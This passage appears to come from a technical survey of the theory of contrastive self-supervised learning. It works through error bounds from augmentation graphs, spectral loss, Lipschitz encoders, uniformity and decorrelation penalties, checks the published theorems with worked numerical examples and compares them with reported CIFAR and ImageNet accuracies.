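This loss has a minimum that can be written down. Let w_x be the total probability of view x. The normalised adjacency matrix A has the entry w(x, x')/√(w_x·w_x') for each pair of views. Stack the vectors √w_x·f(x) as the rows of a matrix F, and measure how well F times its transpose reproduces A. The squared error is the sum over all pairs of views of

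w(x, x')²/(w_x·w_x') − 2·w(x, x')·f(x)·f(x') + w_x·w_x'·( f(x)·f(x') )².

The first term does not depend on the encoder. Since w(x, x') is the probability of a positive pair, the second term equals −2·E f(x)·f(x+). The third is the average squared similarity of independent views. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as finding the best approximation of A with k-dimensional features. By a classical theorem, the solution is the k leading eigenvectors of A, suitably scaled and possibly rotated. A linear probe can undo the rotation and scaling.

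If ten equally common classes share no views and the views within each class are connected, the ten leading eigenvectors identify the classes. The ten-dimensional encoder that minimises the loss then maps all views in a class to the same vector, which has length √10 and is perpendicular to the vectors for the other nine classes.

When a few views cross between classes, let alpha be the error rate of the best possible classifier that sees a single view. Suppose there are two classes and all views are equally likely. The labels this classifier assigns form a vector of zeros and ones. The two views in a positive pair get different labels with probability at most 2·alpha, so the vector varies little across the edges of the graph. Any part of it outside the k leading eigenvectors must vary at a rate of at least λ_(k+1), the (k+1)-th smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian for the whole graph. That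 part must therefore be small, and some linear function of the features matches the classifier's labels with a mean squared error of at most alpha/λ_(k+1). Thresholding this function at one half gives a different label from the classifier's only where the squared error is at least one quarter, so the two disagree on at most a share 4·alpha/λ_(k+1) of views.

The general theorem bounds the linear probe's error rate by a term of order α/ρ², up to logarithmic factors. The quantity ρ measures how many edges one must cut to split the graph into k/2 parts, and k must be at least twice the number of classes. The theorem assumes that the encoder minimises the loss, but HaoChen and colleagues also bound the additional error from training on a finite sample.

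Unlike the bound through V, this guarantee allows a class to consist of several disconnected pieces, such as dog breeds whose views never coincide. The features of such a class point in several directions, which makes V large, but a linear probe can add up those directions to recognise "dog" if the feature space has enough dimensions for all the pieces. If no two photographs share a view, each photograph is its own piece and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the bound degenerates to 0/0.

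The two theories also differ in which photographs must overlap. Wang and colleagues build their graph from the training set. HaoChen and colleagues consider such a graph nearly empty, because two training photographs almost never produce exactly the same view, so they rely on overlap among all the photographs that could occur. To learn about that larger graph from a sample, they assume that the family of encoders contains a minimiser of the loss and is not too complex. Their theory does not require a Lipschitz condition, but it still depends on which functions the network can represent.

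In the 2021 experiments, the spectral loss performed about as well as established methods. After 800 passes through the training data, linear probes on its representations reached 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 66.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.6% and 63.9% for SimCLR, a widely used method based on InfoNCE. On ImageNet, after 100 passes, the spectral loss reached 67.0%, compared with 66.5% to 68.1% for four other methods. The loss was therefore practical as well as convenient for proofs, but these accuracies do not test whether the graph has the assumed structure.

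### Views that change the label

Stronger augmentations connect more photographs within a class, but eventually they connect different classes too. Wang and colleagues showed this with two synthetic classes on a sphere, where each point's views could fall anywhere within a radius r of it. At r = 0.1, each class was connected and separate from the other, and accuracy was 100%. At r = 1.5, the classes had merged and accuracy was 50%.

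The 2025 bound of Zhang and colleagues therefore drops strict label consistency. If the two views in a positive pair have different labels with probability at most alpha, then

Sup_K − log K ≤ Con − log M + 2√V + 4√alpha + e/√M.

Because of the square root, even rare errors loosen the bound considerably. When alpha is 1%, the added term is 0.4. When alpha is a little over 5%, the term reaches 0.93, and for ten classes the bound is then no better than guessing for any encoder.

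Much of this penalty comes from the method of proof. If every view has its own label and the class centres are averages over views with that label, the exact correction is still V − L_align/2, with no separate term for label errors. For example, if an encoder maps each view to a direction determined by its label, and the directions for different classes are perpendicular, mismatched pairs raise L_align to 2·alpha while V stays at 0. For an alpha of 1%, the correction is then −0.01. Label errors still do harm, because training on mismatched pairs pulls classes towards one another, but that harm appears in V and the contrastive loss.

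Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?*, split the spread into two parts instead. One is the spread of positives that kept their label, and the other is the distance of mislabelled positives from the anchor's class centre. The second part vanishes as the label error goes to zero. They also use the spectral loss to bound the error rate of a linear probe by

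4·alpha/λ_(k+1) + 8·alpha,

where alpha is now the probability that a view has a different label from its photograph. With an alpha of 0.1% and an eigenvalue of 0.1, this guarantees at most 4.8% errors. With an alpha of 1%, the guarantee is only 48%.

To reduce alpha, Chen and colleagues compress each photograph before augmenting it, using a truncated singular value decomposition that keeps the q strongest patterns in the image and discards fine detail. Mild compression improved accuracy slightly, but stronger compression reduced it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 68.8% without compression to 69.9% at q = 20, but was 68.3% at q = 10. On STL-10, it rose from 71.5% to 73.1% at q = 90, but was 67.5% at q = 10.

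This pattern fits the idea that compression first removes irrelevant detail and then starts to remove the object. However, the paper assumes that the label error falls and then rises in this way. Accuracy alone cannot confirm this, because compression can also weaken the connections in the graph. Accuracy fell in all six settings when the number of feature dimensions, k, went from 1,024 to 2,048. This goes against the bound, because the eigenvalue λ_(k+1) cannot decrease as k grows, so more dimensions should never make the guarantee worse. Chen and colleagues do not explain the drop.

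### Replacing identical views with a kernel

Weak alignment relaxes the condition on the encoder but leaves the condition on the views strict. Two wheel crops that differ in a single pixel are different inputs, so if nothing else connects their photographs, the graph has no edge between them. Without a Lipschitz condition, even perfect alignment then places no limit on the distance between the two crops' features.

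Dufumier, Barbano and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Contrastive Learning with Kernel*, avoid this by adding edges from another source. Their kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, compares whole photographs, for instance using features from a pretrained generative model. Two photographs count as neighbours if they share a view or if their kernel similarity is within a margin eta of the maximum. Only the combined graph has to connect each class.

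Their loss first averages the features of each photograph's views and then pushes these averages apart. It has no separate alignment term, because an average of unit vectors has length 1 only if all the vectors agree, and longer averages can lie further apart. On the supervised side, they use a similar loss that decreases as the class centres move apart. If shared views alone connect each class, the supervised loss exceeds the contrastive one by at most 8D·epsilon, with no term for the number of negatives. With kernel edges, the allowance becomes

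4D·(2·epsilon + β·eta),

where β stays bounded as the batch grows, plus an error that shrinks with the fourth root of the batch size. Halving that error takes a batch sixteen times as large.

The kernel made a large difference when augmentations were too weak to connect the classes. Without cropping and colour changes, SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 83.1% to 24.5%, while the kernel method still reached 69.2%. Most of that accuracy came from the generative model, whose features alone scored 66.7%. The kernel method added more on CIFAR-100, where it reached 36.0%, compared with 26.2% for the generative features and 6.6% for SimCLR.

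In another experiment, Dufumier and colleagues disrupted the overlap directly by attaching random bits to each CIFAR-10 photograph and keeping them the same in all its views, so that only photographs with matching bits could share a view. Ten bits divide the 50,000 photographs into 1,024 groups of about 49. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 13.7%, and the kernel method's from 82.7% to 68.4%. The overlap theory predicts this collapse, but another explanation is possible. The bits make photographs easy to tell apart, so the encoder may have learned them and ignored the picture.

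Waida, Andéol and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Mechanism of Contrastive Learning via Similarity Structure*, apply a kernel to features rather than to photographs. Their loss is a weight times the average kernel similarity of negative pairs, minus the average kernel similarity of positive pairs. Their theory assumes that two inputs of the same class have a statistical similarity above some threshold, instead of assuming shared views. With the dot product as the kernel and a weight of 1, the loss divided by t is at most InfoNCE − log M, so a low InfoNCE value implies a low kernel loss. This lets them study several contrastive losses together, whereas the spectral guarantee applies to only one. They also prove a bound on the classification error and describe its assumptions about the encoder as more realistic than those of Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. The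 encoder's outputs must be bounded and, before normalisation, must stay away from zero.

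## How alignment bounds the error of a Lipschitz encoder

A Lipschitz encoder must give nearly the same features to two crops of a wheel that differ in a single pixel. Huang and colleagues base their bound on this property, so views of different photographs only need to be similar, not identical. Their paper was released in 2021 and appeared at ICLR in 2023, and several later analyses reuse its proof.

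### The distance between the closest views

Huang and colleagues define the augmented distance between two inputs as the smallest distance between any view of one and any view of the other:

d_A(x_1, x_2) = min |x_1' − x_2'|,

where x_1' ranges over the views of x_1 and x_2' over those of x_2. For the two dogs in front of different backgrounds, this is the distance between the crops of their heads. If one dog is a husky, the heads may have the same shape but different colours, and colour distortion can then bring the views closer still. Adding transformations can only lower the minimum.

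Raw distance would be a poor substitute because it can put a photograph of a dog closer to a photograph of a cat than to a crop of itself, as in an example from *Bringing Generative Learning to Representation Learning* (Jiao, Ma and colleagues, 2025).

A set of transformations is a (sigma, delta)-augmentation if every class has a main part that contains at least a share sigma of the class and in which any two inputs have an augmented distance of at most delta. With sigma = 0.9, for instance, the main part contains at least nine tenths of the dogs, and any two dogs in it have views within delta of each other. The definition does not restrict the rest. Huang and colleagues also assume that each input is one of its own views and that inputs from different classes never produce the same view.

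The definition must cover every pair because augmented distances do not obey the triangle inequality. One photograph may share a view with a second, and the second with a third, even if the first and third share none. In the chain of five photographs used earlier for the overlap bounds, only neighbours share views. If distinct views are more than delta apart, the main part can hold only two of the five, so sigma is 0.4. The smooth-encoder account therefore allows views to be close rather than identical, but it still requires close views for every pair in the main part, not just a chain of photographs linking them.

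### From one dog to the other in three steps

An input is well aligned if the features of all its views lie within epsilon of one another, and R_epsilon is the probability that an input is not well aligned. Let x_1 and x_2 be two well-aligned dog images from the main part of their class, and let x_1* and x_2* be their closest pair of views, such as the head crops.

1. The features f(x_1) and f(x_1*) are at most epsilon apart, because both belong to views of the first dog.
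2. The features f(x_1*) and f(x_2*) are at most L·delta apart, because the two crops are at most delta apart and the encoder stretches distances by at most L.
3. The features f(x_2*) and f(x_2) are at most epsilon apart, because both belong to views of the second dog.

Adding the steps gives

|f(x_1) − f(x_2)| ≤ L·delta + 2·epsilon.

The same limit holds for any other view of the second dog. It is 0.09 when L = 5, delta = 0.006 and epsilon = 0.03. *Unsupervised Transfer Learning via Adversarial Contrastive Training* (Duan, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a merging of clusters. The views of each input form a tight cluster, and two such clusters are so close that they count as one.

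The first and third steps hold with epsilon = 0 for the encoder that spreads different photographs apart but gives all views of the same photograph the same features. But the two dogs' head crops are within delta of each other, and this encoder gives them perpendicular features, which are 1.41 apart on the unit sphere. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 1.41/delta, so requiring a much smaller L rules it out.

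### From close features to few errors

Huang and colleagues first bound the error of any classifier that is right on every well-aligned input in the main parts (Lemma 3.1). Such a classifier can be wrong only on inputs outside the main parts, which have probability at most 1 − sigma, or on inputs that are not well aligned, which have probability R_epsilon. Its error rate is therefore at most (1 − sigma) + R_epsilon.

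Lemma 3.2 gives a condition under which the nearest-centre classifier is right on those inputs. Let all features have length r, and let p_l be the probability of class l. The classifier gets every well-aligned input in the main part of class l right if, for every other class k,

mu_l·mu_k < r²·( 1 − rho − √(2·rho) − Delta/2 ),

where

rho = 2(1 − sigma) + 2·R_epsilon/p_l + sigma·(L·delta + 2·epsilon)/r,

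Delta = 1 − (length of the shortest class centre)²/r².

Theorem 1 combines the two lemmas. If the condition holds for every pair of classes, with rho computed for the rarest class, then

error rate ≤ (1 − sigma) + R_epsilon.

The quantity rho bounds how far the dot product of an input's feature with its own class centre can fall below r², since f(x)·mu_l ≥ r²(1 − rho). The centre is an average over the class, so f(x)·mu_l is the average of f(x)'s dot products with the features of the class members. Well-aligned members of the main part have features within L·delta + 2·epsilon of f(x), so their dot products with f(x) are at least r² − r(L·delta + 2·epsilon). The other members' features could be on the opposite side of the sphere, where the dot product is −r² instead of r². This difference of 2r² explains the factor 2 in the first two terms of rho. R_epsilon is divided by p_l because all the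 badly aligned inputs might belong to one class.

Huang and colleagues omit the factor of 2 from R_epsilon/p_l, but it follows from their own algebra, and the newer proof by Jiao and colleagues includes it.

The square root comes from bounding the dot product of f(x) with the centres of other classes. Expanding the squared distance between f(x) and its own centre mu_l shows that it is at most 2·rho·r², so moving from mu_l to f(x) can raise the dot product with another centre mu_k by at most r²·√(2·rho). The last term, Delta/2, is there because the nearest-centre classifier favours shorter centres. For unit-length features, Delta is the within-class spread V of the most spread-out class, so this condition also depends on the quantity that the contrastive loss does not control.

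In the ideal case, every two inputs of a class share a view and alignment is perfect. Then rho and Delta are 0, and the condition becomes mu_l·mu_k < r², which any two different centres satisfy. The theorem requires only as much separation between centres as the imperfections in rho make necessary, whereas uniformity requires all features to spread evenly over the sphere. The role of the regularisation term is to separate the centres by the required amount.

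### How much imperfection the condition allows

Suppose the centres are perpendicular and have the full length r. Delta is then 0, and the condition reads 1 − rho − √(2·rho) > 0. It holds when rho is below 2 − √3, or about 0.268. Each source of imperfection gets the following limit if all the others are absent and r = 1:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| sigma, the share of a class in its main part | above 0.866 |
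| R_epsilon with 10 balanced classes | below 1.3% |
| R_epsilon with 1,000 balanced classes | below 0.013% |
| epsilon | below 0.134 |
| L·delta | below 0.268 |

Huang and colleagues' printed formula omits a factor and would allow twice as much misalignment, 2.7% for 10 classes and 0.027% for 1,000. With the factor restored, for 1,000 classes, at most 134 photographs in a million may have even one pair of views more than epsilon apart.

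These imperfections all add to rho, which must stay small enough for the theorem's guarantee to hold. With ten balanced classes, sigma = 0.97 adds 0.060 and an R_epsilon of 0.2% adds 0.040. L·delta = 0.03 and epsilon = 0.03 together add another 0.087, so rho is 0.187 and the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 3.2%. With a hundred classes, the same R_epsilon alone adds 0.4, and the guarantee no longer holds.

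The limit of 0.268 is optimistic because it assumes that each class centre has full length r, which is true only if all the features in the class coincide. The inequality f(x)·mu_l ≥ r²(1 − rho) implies only that the centre's length is at least r(1 − rho), so Delta can be as large as 2·rho − rho². Allowing for this worst case lowers the limit on rho to about 0.196, which the ten-class example still narrowly satisfies.

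The theorem applies only when it can guarantee a low error rate. Because rho includes the terms 2(1 − sigma) and 2·R_epsilon/p_l, keeping rho below 0.268 keeps the guaranteed error rate below 13.4%. Moving the centres as far apart as geometry permits raises this limit to 15.8% for ten classes and 13.6% for a hundred. An encoder with a higher nearest-centre error rate cannot meet the theorem's condition, however useful its features are.

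Jiao and colleagues, whose bound relies on the same kind of condition, report linear-probe accuracies of 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 67.7% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result is within the theorem's range, but the error rate on CIFAR-100 is 32.3%, so the condition must fail there unless the nearest-centre classifier is far more accurate than the trained probe. The theorem does not explain most of the improvement from chance to 67.7% accuracy.

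*An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* avoids such a cut-off by putting feature distances directly into the bound. Let "near" be the average distance from the feature of a view to the closest feature among the views of another photograph in the same class. Let "far" be the largest distance between the features of two views of one photograph, averaged over photographs. With one negative, the bound on the mean classifier's loss for two-class tasks is

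( Con − q·log 2 + near + 5·far ) / (1 − q),

where Con is the InfoNCE loss and q the collision probability. For ten perpendicular classes, each mapped to a single point, it equals the true loss of 0.313. If near and far are both 0.03, it rises by 0.2 but stays below 0.693, the loss from guessing. For the encoder that scatters photographs, near is 1.41 and the bound is 1.84, which correctly guarantees nothing.

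This bound worsens gradually and contains no Lipschitz constant L, which would be needed only to bound "near" using distances between images. The factor 5 drops to 1 if each photograph's feature is the average over its views. But "far", like R_epsilon, depends on the worst pair of views, whereas training minimises an average.

### From the average pair to the worst pair

Theorem 2 of Huang and colleagues connects the two:

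R_epsilon ≤ eta(epsilon)·√L_align.

The factor eta depends on epsilon, on the transformations and on L, but not on anything else about the encoder.

If there are only m transformations, all equally likely, Jiao and colleagues prove the bound by counting pairs of views, which requires no smoothness. A photograph has m² ordered pairs of views, and the largest feature distance between any pair is at most the sum of all m² distances, which is m² times their average. So if the largest distance exceeds epsilon, the photograph's average distance exceeds epsilon/m². By Markov's inequality, the share of such photographs is at most the average distance over all photographs divided by epsilon/m². That overall average is at most √L_align, so the share is at most (m²/epsilon)√L_align, which gives eta = m²/epsilon.

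Counting fails for colour distortion, however, because its strength varies continuously. Suppose the encoder sends views to one point if their distortion strength falls in a tiny range that has probability one in a million, and sends all other views to the opposite point. A positive pair is split between the two points in about two draws per million, so L_align is only 0.000008. Yet every photograph has a pair of views at distance 2, so R_epsilon is 1 for any epsilon below 2.

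Such an encoder is impossible if small changes in strength produce only small changes in the image, and small changes in the image produce only small changes in the features. The features then cannot jump to the opposite point and back within a tiny range of strengths. To move far, they need a range wide enough for random draws to hit it regularly, which raises L_align. Both kinds of smoothness are needed, because otherwise the transformation or the encoder could produce the jump.

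Let the transformations have n continuous settings, each between 0 and 1, and let C be the largest factor by which changing the settings can change the image. To make the argument precise, Huang and colleagues divide the space of settings into small cubes with edge length h. Within a cube, features differ by at most √n·L·C·h. The distance between the two views whose features are farthest apart is therefore at most the average distance between views from their two cubes, plus 2√n·L·C·h. Because there are finitely many cubes, the counting argument applies again.

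They assume that half of all views come from the continuous transformations and half from m discrete ones, among which they include crops and flips. The result is

eta(epsilon) = min over h of 4·max(1, m²·h^(2n)) / ( h^(2n)·(epsilon − 2√n·L·C·h) ),

with h between 0 and epsilon/(2√n·L·C). Smaller cubes reduce the variation inside each one, but random views also land in any given pair of cubes less often. This makes eta grow quickly as epsilon shrinks. Once the cubes outnumber the discrete transformations, halving epsilon multiplies eta by 8 if there is one continuous setting and by 512 if there are four.

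One can choose whichever epsilon gives the best guarantee, because it is not a setting of the training procedure. With a smaller epsilon, the other imperfections counted in rho can be larger, but R_epsilon is harder to bound.

*Data-Efficient Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Joshi and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) uses the two theorems to choose which photographs to train on. Leaving out a photograph raises the bound on R_epsilon in proportion to L, eta and that photograph's distance from the closest one kept, with distance averaged over all pairs of their views. The method therefore keeps photographs whose views resemble those of many others in the class. It could discard 20% of CIFAR-100 and 40% of STL-10 without reducing accuracy.

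The experiments measured similarity using the features of another trained network, because pixel distances between photographs are nearly all large and very sensitive to noise. The results support the idea that similar views connect the photographs in a class, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem, because its delta is a pixel distance.

### Larger datasets need closer views

Duan et al. and Jiao et al. extend the argument to encoders trained on finite samples and to target data that differ somewhat from the training data. Neither method uses negative samples. Duan et al. penalise correlations between feature coordinates, while Jiao et al. push the feature distribution towards a prescribed one. The three steps from one dog to the other work the same way for both methods, because they depend only on alignment, the closeness of views and the Lipschitz constant.

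With finite samples, the network must be flexible enough to approximate the ideal encoder, so Duan and colleagues let the permitted Lipschitz constant L grow with the number of unlabelled photographs. Delta then has to shrink faster than L grows to keep L·delta small. They therefore assume a sequence of improving augmentations in which delta goes to 0 and sigma goes to 1. Jiao and colleagues keep L fixed but make the same assumption about the limits of delta and sigma. More photographs alone do not reduce the term 1 − sigma in either bound.

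The rest of the error bound shrinks with more data, but extremely slowly. In Jiao and colleagues' analysis, when training and target data have the same distribution, the part that depends on the number N of unlabelled photographs falls like N^(−1/(2d+4)), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so for 50,000 images this factor is 0.998, compared with 1 for a single image.

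## How the regularisation term keeps class centres apart

The regularisation term has to prevent collapse to a single point and, for the Lipschitz bound, keep the class centres far enough apart. Wang and Isola argue that the term spreads all features evenly over the sphere, while Huang and colleagues argue that it pushes the class centres apart. These two goals partly conflict in a high-dimensional feature space.

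### Spreading all features evenly

Wang and Isola measure uniformity by averaging exp(−2|u − w|²) over independently drawn features u and w and taking the logarithm. The result is 0 if all features coincide and becomes more negative as they spread out. Only the uniform distribution on the sphere minimises it.

Their limit theorem from 2020 connects this measure to InfoNCE. As the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

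−E u·v/t + E log [ average over n of exp(u·n/t) ].

Only perfectly aligned encoders minimise the first part of the limiting loss. If some encoder can spread its features exactly uniformly over the sphere, then the encoders that do so are the only ones that minimise the second part. The distance from the limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√M, where M is the number of negative samples. With a finite set of photographs, no encoder can be both perfectly aligned and exactly uniform, because perfect alignment leaves one point per photograph and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere.

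Wang and Isola trained networks to map CIFAR-10 images onto a circle. Contrastive training spread the features more evenly than training with labels did. On larger image and text tasks, alignment and uniformity correlated closely with downstream performance. Training directly on these two measures worked at least as well as training on the contrastive loss.

The uniformity term does not depend on class labels, however. In a high-dimensional space, an encoder that scatters different photographs but keeps views of the same photograph together scores close to −4, nearly the best possible value. An encoder that gives each of ten classes its own perpendicular direction scores only −2.15, even though it classifies perfectly. With a hundred classes, it would score −3.57.

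Uniformity also limits how far apart class centres can be. Uniform features have the same variance in each of the d dimensions, but K class centres can differ along at most K − 1 directions, so at most (K − 1)/d of the variance can lie between classes. For ten classes in 128 dimensions that is 7%, so the within-class spread V is at least 0.93.

Classes can be easy to separate even when their centres are close to the origin. Suppose features evenly cover the unit sphere in 128 dimensions and two classes occupy opposite halves. A linear classifier makes no errors, yet each class centre is only 0.07 from the origin and V is 0.995. If the two classes were mixed at random, uniformity would be unchanged but accuracy would fall to 50%. The nearest-centre theorem of Huang and colleagues cannot guarantee accuracy even when the classes occupy opposite halves, because it requires features to be close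 to their class centre.

### A bound on the similarity of class centres

Theorem 3 of Huang and colleagues links the similarity of two centres to the regularisation term of InfoNCE with one negative, t = 1 and unit-length features:

mu_k·mu_l ≤ log( exp( (L_reg + slack)/(p_k·p_l) ) − exp(1 − epsilon) ).

The slack is zero if alignment is perfect and every pair of photographs in a class shares a view. Otherwise, it grows with epsilon, R_epsilon, L·delta and 1 − sigma. For a fixed slack, a smaller L_reg lowers the upper bound on the similarity.

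The values are far too large to be useful, though. Take the ideal case, with epsilon and the slack both zero. Two unit vectors always have a dot product of at most 1, so the theorem adds information only if its right-hand side is below 1. That requires

L_reg < p_k·p_l·log(2e) = 1.693·p_k·p_l.

The product p_k·p_l is at most 1/4, so L_reg would have to be below 0.423. But perfect alignment makes the positive similarity 1, and the negative similarity is at least −1, so L_reg is at least log(e + 1/e), or 1.127. Imperfect alignment can lower L_reg, but the slack in the proof then grows by more than L_reg falls, so no encoder can meet the requirement.

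The appendix shows where the bound becomes so loose. The proof first replaces individual features by class centres, which gives

L_reg + slack ≥ sum over all classes a and b of p_a·p_b·log( exp(1 − epsilon) + exp(mu_a·mu_b) ).

In the ideal case this is an equality. The last step then keeps only the term for one pair of classes, which has a weight of just 1/100 when there are ten balanced classes. For ten perpendicular classes, L_reg is 1.351 and the theorem gives an upper bound of about 135 on a dot product that is actually 0. Theorem 3 therefore establishes the direction of the dependence but does not give a usable bound.

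### Solving the equation for two classes

For two balanced classes, there is no need to drop anything. Suppose each class occupies one point and c is the cosine between the two centres. Half of all negatives come from the anchor's own class and have similarity 1, while the other half have similarity c. Hence

L_reg = ( 1.693 + log(e + exp(c)) )/2,

and solving for c gives

c = log( exp(2·L_reg)/(2e) − e ).

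| Position of the two centres | c | L_reg | Upper limit on c from Theorem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | −1 | 1.410 | 5.63 |
| Perpendicular | 0 | 1.503 | 6.01 |
| Identical | 1 | 1.693 | 6.77 |

In this case L_reg determines the angle between the centres exactly, and any value below 1.693 means that a nearest-centre classifier makes no errors.

With more classes, L_reg controls only the average similarity well. For K balanced classes at single points, Jensen's inequality shows that the average cosine between different centres is at most

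log( exp( (L_reg − 1.693/K)/(1 − 1/K) ) − e ).

For ten perpendicular classes, this correctly gives 0. But the average over pairs can be good even when one pair is poorly separated. If two of the ten classes move to the same point, accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, but L_reg rises by only 0.0076. With a hundred classes, the rise would be 0.000076. Any bound on the worst pair must therefore weaken rapidly as the number of classes grows, and the factor p_k·p_l in Theorem 3 reflects this real difficulty.

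A worst-pair guarantee is still possible if L_reg is extremely close to its minimum, which is 1.3254 for ten balanced classes at single points. The mean of all features has a squared length of at least zero, so the similarities cannot all be very negative. By Jensen's inequality, L_reg must then be at least 1.3281 if any two classes coincide. A lower value rules out a merged pair, but it must be within 0.0027 of the minimum. The guarantee also requires the classes to have collapsed to points, because the encoder that scatters photographs reaches 1.313 without separating any classes.

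### Why the penalty must not be linear

One might try to simplify the loss by penalising the similarity of negatives directly:

loss = −E u·v + λ·E u·n,

where λ is a positive weight. Since E u·n is the squared length of the overall mean feature, the penalty is zero whenever that mean is zero. As Huang and colleagues point out, an encoder can achieve this by sending many classes to just two opposite points.

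With ten classes, five at each point, alignment is perfect and the linear penalty is at its minimum, but a linear classifier can reach only 20% accuracy. Ten classes spaced as far apart as possible also have a mean of zero, so this loss is the same for both encoders. InfoNCE is lower for the spread-out classes because its log-sum-exp term is convex. A high similarity raises that term more than an equally large negative one lowers it, so for a given average the term is smallest when the similarities are about equal.

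The temperature determines how strong this preference is. With one negative, the InfoNCE loss is higher for the two-point encoder than for the well-spaced encoder by 0.277 at t = 0.1, 0.085 at t = 1 and 0.001 at t = 10. High temperatures shrink the differences between similarities inside the exponentials, so the loss behaves almost like the linear one. Huang and colleagues use this limit to explain an earlier observation that features become less uniform as the temperature rises.

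### Decorrelating the coordinates

The 2021 method Barlow Twins prevents collapse without negative samples. It rescales each of the d feature coordinates to mean zero and variance one, then computes the cross-correlation matrix F. Each entry F_ij is the average product of coordinate i in one view and coordinate j in the other. The loss pushes the diagonal entries towards 1 and all others towards 0.

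The diagonal entries control alignment. Because each coordinate has variance one,

L_align = sum over i of (2 − 2·F_ii) ≤ 2·√( d·D ),

where D is the sum of the squares (1 − F_ii)². The equality comes from expanding the squared distance, and the inequality, Lemma 4.1 of Huang and colleagues, is Cauchy–Schwarz. It is exact if all the diagonal entries are equal. With 128 coordinates and every F_ii at 0.95, both sides are 12.8, which is 0.1 after rescaling the features to unit length. Inserting the lemma into the bound on R_epsilon gives an error term proportional to the fourth root of D, so halving that term requires D to fall by a factor of sixteen.

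For the class centres, Theorem 4 assumes features of length √d and gives

mu_k·mu_l ≤ √( (2/(p_k·p_l))·( C + slack − (d − K)/2 ) ),

where C is the sum of squared differences between the entries of F and those of the identity matrix. The slack, a different quantity from the one in Theorem 3, again vanishes in the ideal case. If d = K = 10 and ten balanced classes have perpendicular centres of length √10, then F is the identity, C is 0 and the bound gives 0, the true value. (This example leaves out the centring of the coordinates.)

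The theorem's upper limit can become uninformative when there are more dimensions than classes. If ten classes occupy single points in 128 dimensions, F has rank at most ten, whereas the identity has rank 128. The total variance of 128 must fit into at most ten directions, so C is at least 1,510. The upper limit on the dot product is then at least 539, but two vectors of length √128 already cannot have a dot product above 128.

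So the cross-correlation loss, like uniformity, discourages classes from collapsing to points when d is much larger than K. It still works well in practice, which Theorem 4 does not explain. Using the same five kinds of transformation and a nearest-neighbour test, Huang and colleagues measured 86.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for Barlow Twins and 89.8% for SimCLR. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 58.0% and 57.7%, respectively.

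### Choosing the distribution in advance

Jiao and colleagues build separated groups into the training target, a reference distribution with a small cloud of points around each of K' chosen perpendicular directions on the sphere. Their loss is L_align plus a multiple of the Mallows (or Wasserstein) distance between this reference distribution and the distribution of the features. That distance is the smallest average distance the points of one distribution must move to produce the other.

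Their theorem, first released in 2025, covers the case of one cloud per class. If training and target data have the same distribution, the dot product between any two class centres is at most a constant times the loss. Whenever the separation condition also holds, the error rate of the nearest-centre classifier is at most

(1 − sigma) + constant·√loss/epsilon.

Unlike the bound in Theorem 3 of Huang and colleagues, this bound on the centres goes to zero as the loss does. But it needs an assumption that cannot be checked from the loss. Suppose there are two balanced classes and the encoder sends half of each class to each of the reference distribution's two clouds. The overall distribution then matches the reference perfectly, and alignment is also perfect if all views of a photograph map to the same point. Yet both classes have the same centre.

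Jiao and colleagues exclude this case with an identifiability assumption. It matches each class to one cloud and requires the probability mass that goes elsewhere to be at most a constant times the Mallows distance. When that distance is zero, every class must fill exactly one cloud. This is very close to what the theorem is meant to prove, although the paper also gives a geometric condition that implies the assumption.

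Their most successful experiments use more clouds than classes. On CIFAR-100, linear-probe accuracy rose from 45.8% with 32 clouds to 67.7% with 384. On CIFAR-10, also with 384 clouds, groups of features within a class showed recognisable variants, such as horses' heads and whole horses with riders. If 384 perpendicular clouds were divided evenly among ten classes, each class centre would have a length of only 0.16, but a linear probe could still add up the directions that belong to a class. The main theorem does not cover cases with more clouds than classes. An extension does, but assumes that the finer groups satisfy the same conditions and that a further algorithm can recover them from the coarse labels.

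### Isotropic Gaussian features

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) argues that features should follow the same target distribution whatever the classes are. Its method trains an encoder to predict the features of one view from those of others, and replaces negative samples with a penalty called SIGReg. SIGReg projects a batch of features onto random directions and tests whether each projection looks like a standard normal distribution. If the projection onto every direction is standard normal, the features have an isotropic Gaussian distribution, with the same variance in every direction.

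The argument starts from a linear probe that fits numerical labels by least squares. For a fixed total variance of the features, the total variance of the fitted weights is smallest when the features have equal variance in all directions. With two directions, the total variance of the weights is proportional to 1/v_1 + 1/v_2, where v_1 and v_2 are the variances of the features. This sum is 2 for variances of 1 and 1, but 5.56 for 1.8 and 0.2. However, the average variance of the predictions on the training inputs is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the noise, the number of directions and the number of examples.

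The result on bias applies when the probe also penalises large weights. For any unequal variances, there is then a task on which the bias is larger than it would be with equal variances. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per example. If both directions have a variance of 1, the penalty shrinks every weight by 9%. If the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, it shrinks the weight on the higher-variance direction by 5% and the weight on the lower-variance one by 33%. Unequal variances therefore increase the bias if the label depends on the lower-variance direction, but reduce it if the label depends on the higher-variance one.

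For nearest-neighbour prediction, Balestriero and LeCun study the squared bias averaged over inputs. When the neighbourhood is small, the leading term of this averaged squared bias is proportional to the average squared slope of the log density of the features. Among distributions with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises this term. The calculation assumes that the label's slope has no preferred direction. The label's curvature adds a remainder of the same order in the neighbourhood's radius, so the term they minimise is only part of the bias.

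These results concern regression bias and variance, and do not bound classification error by the value of the training loss. They also assume the label is a smooth function of the features. An encoder that maps photographs to random points can have perfectly Gaussian features, but neighbouring features then have unrelated labels. Smoothness still has to come from alignment and overlapping views.

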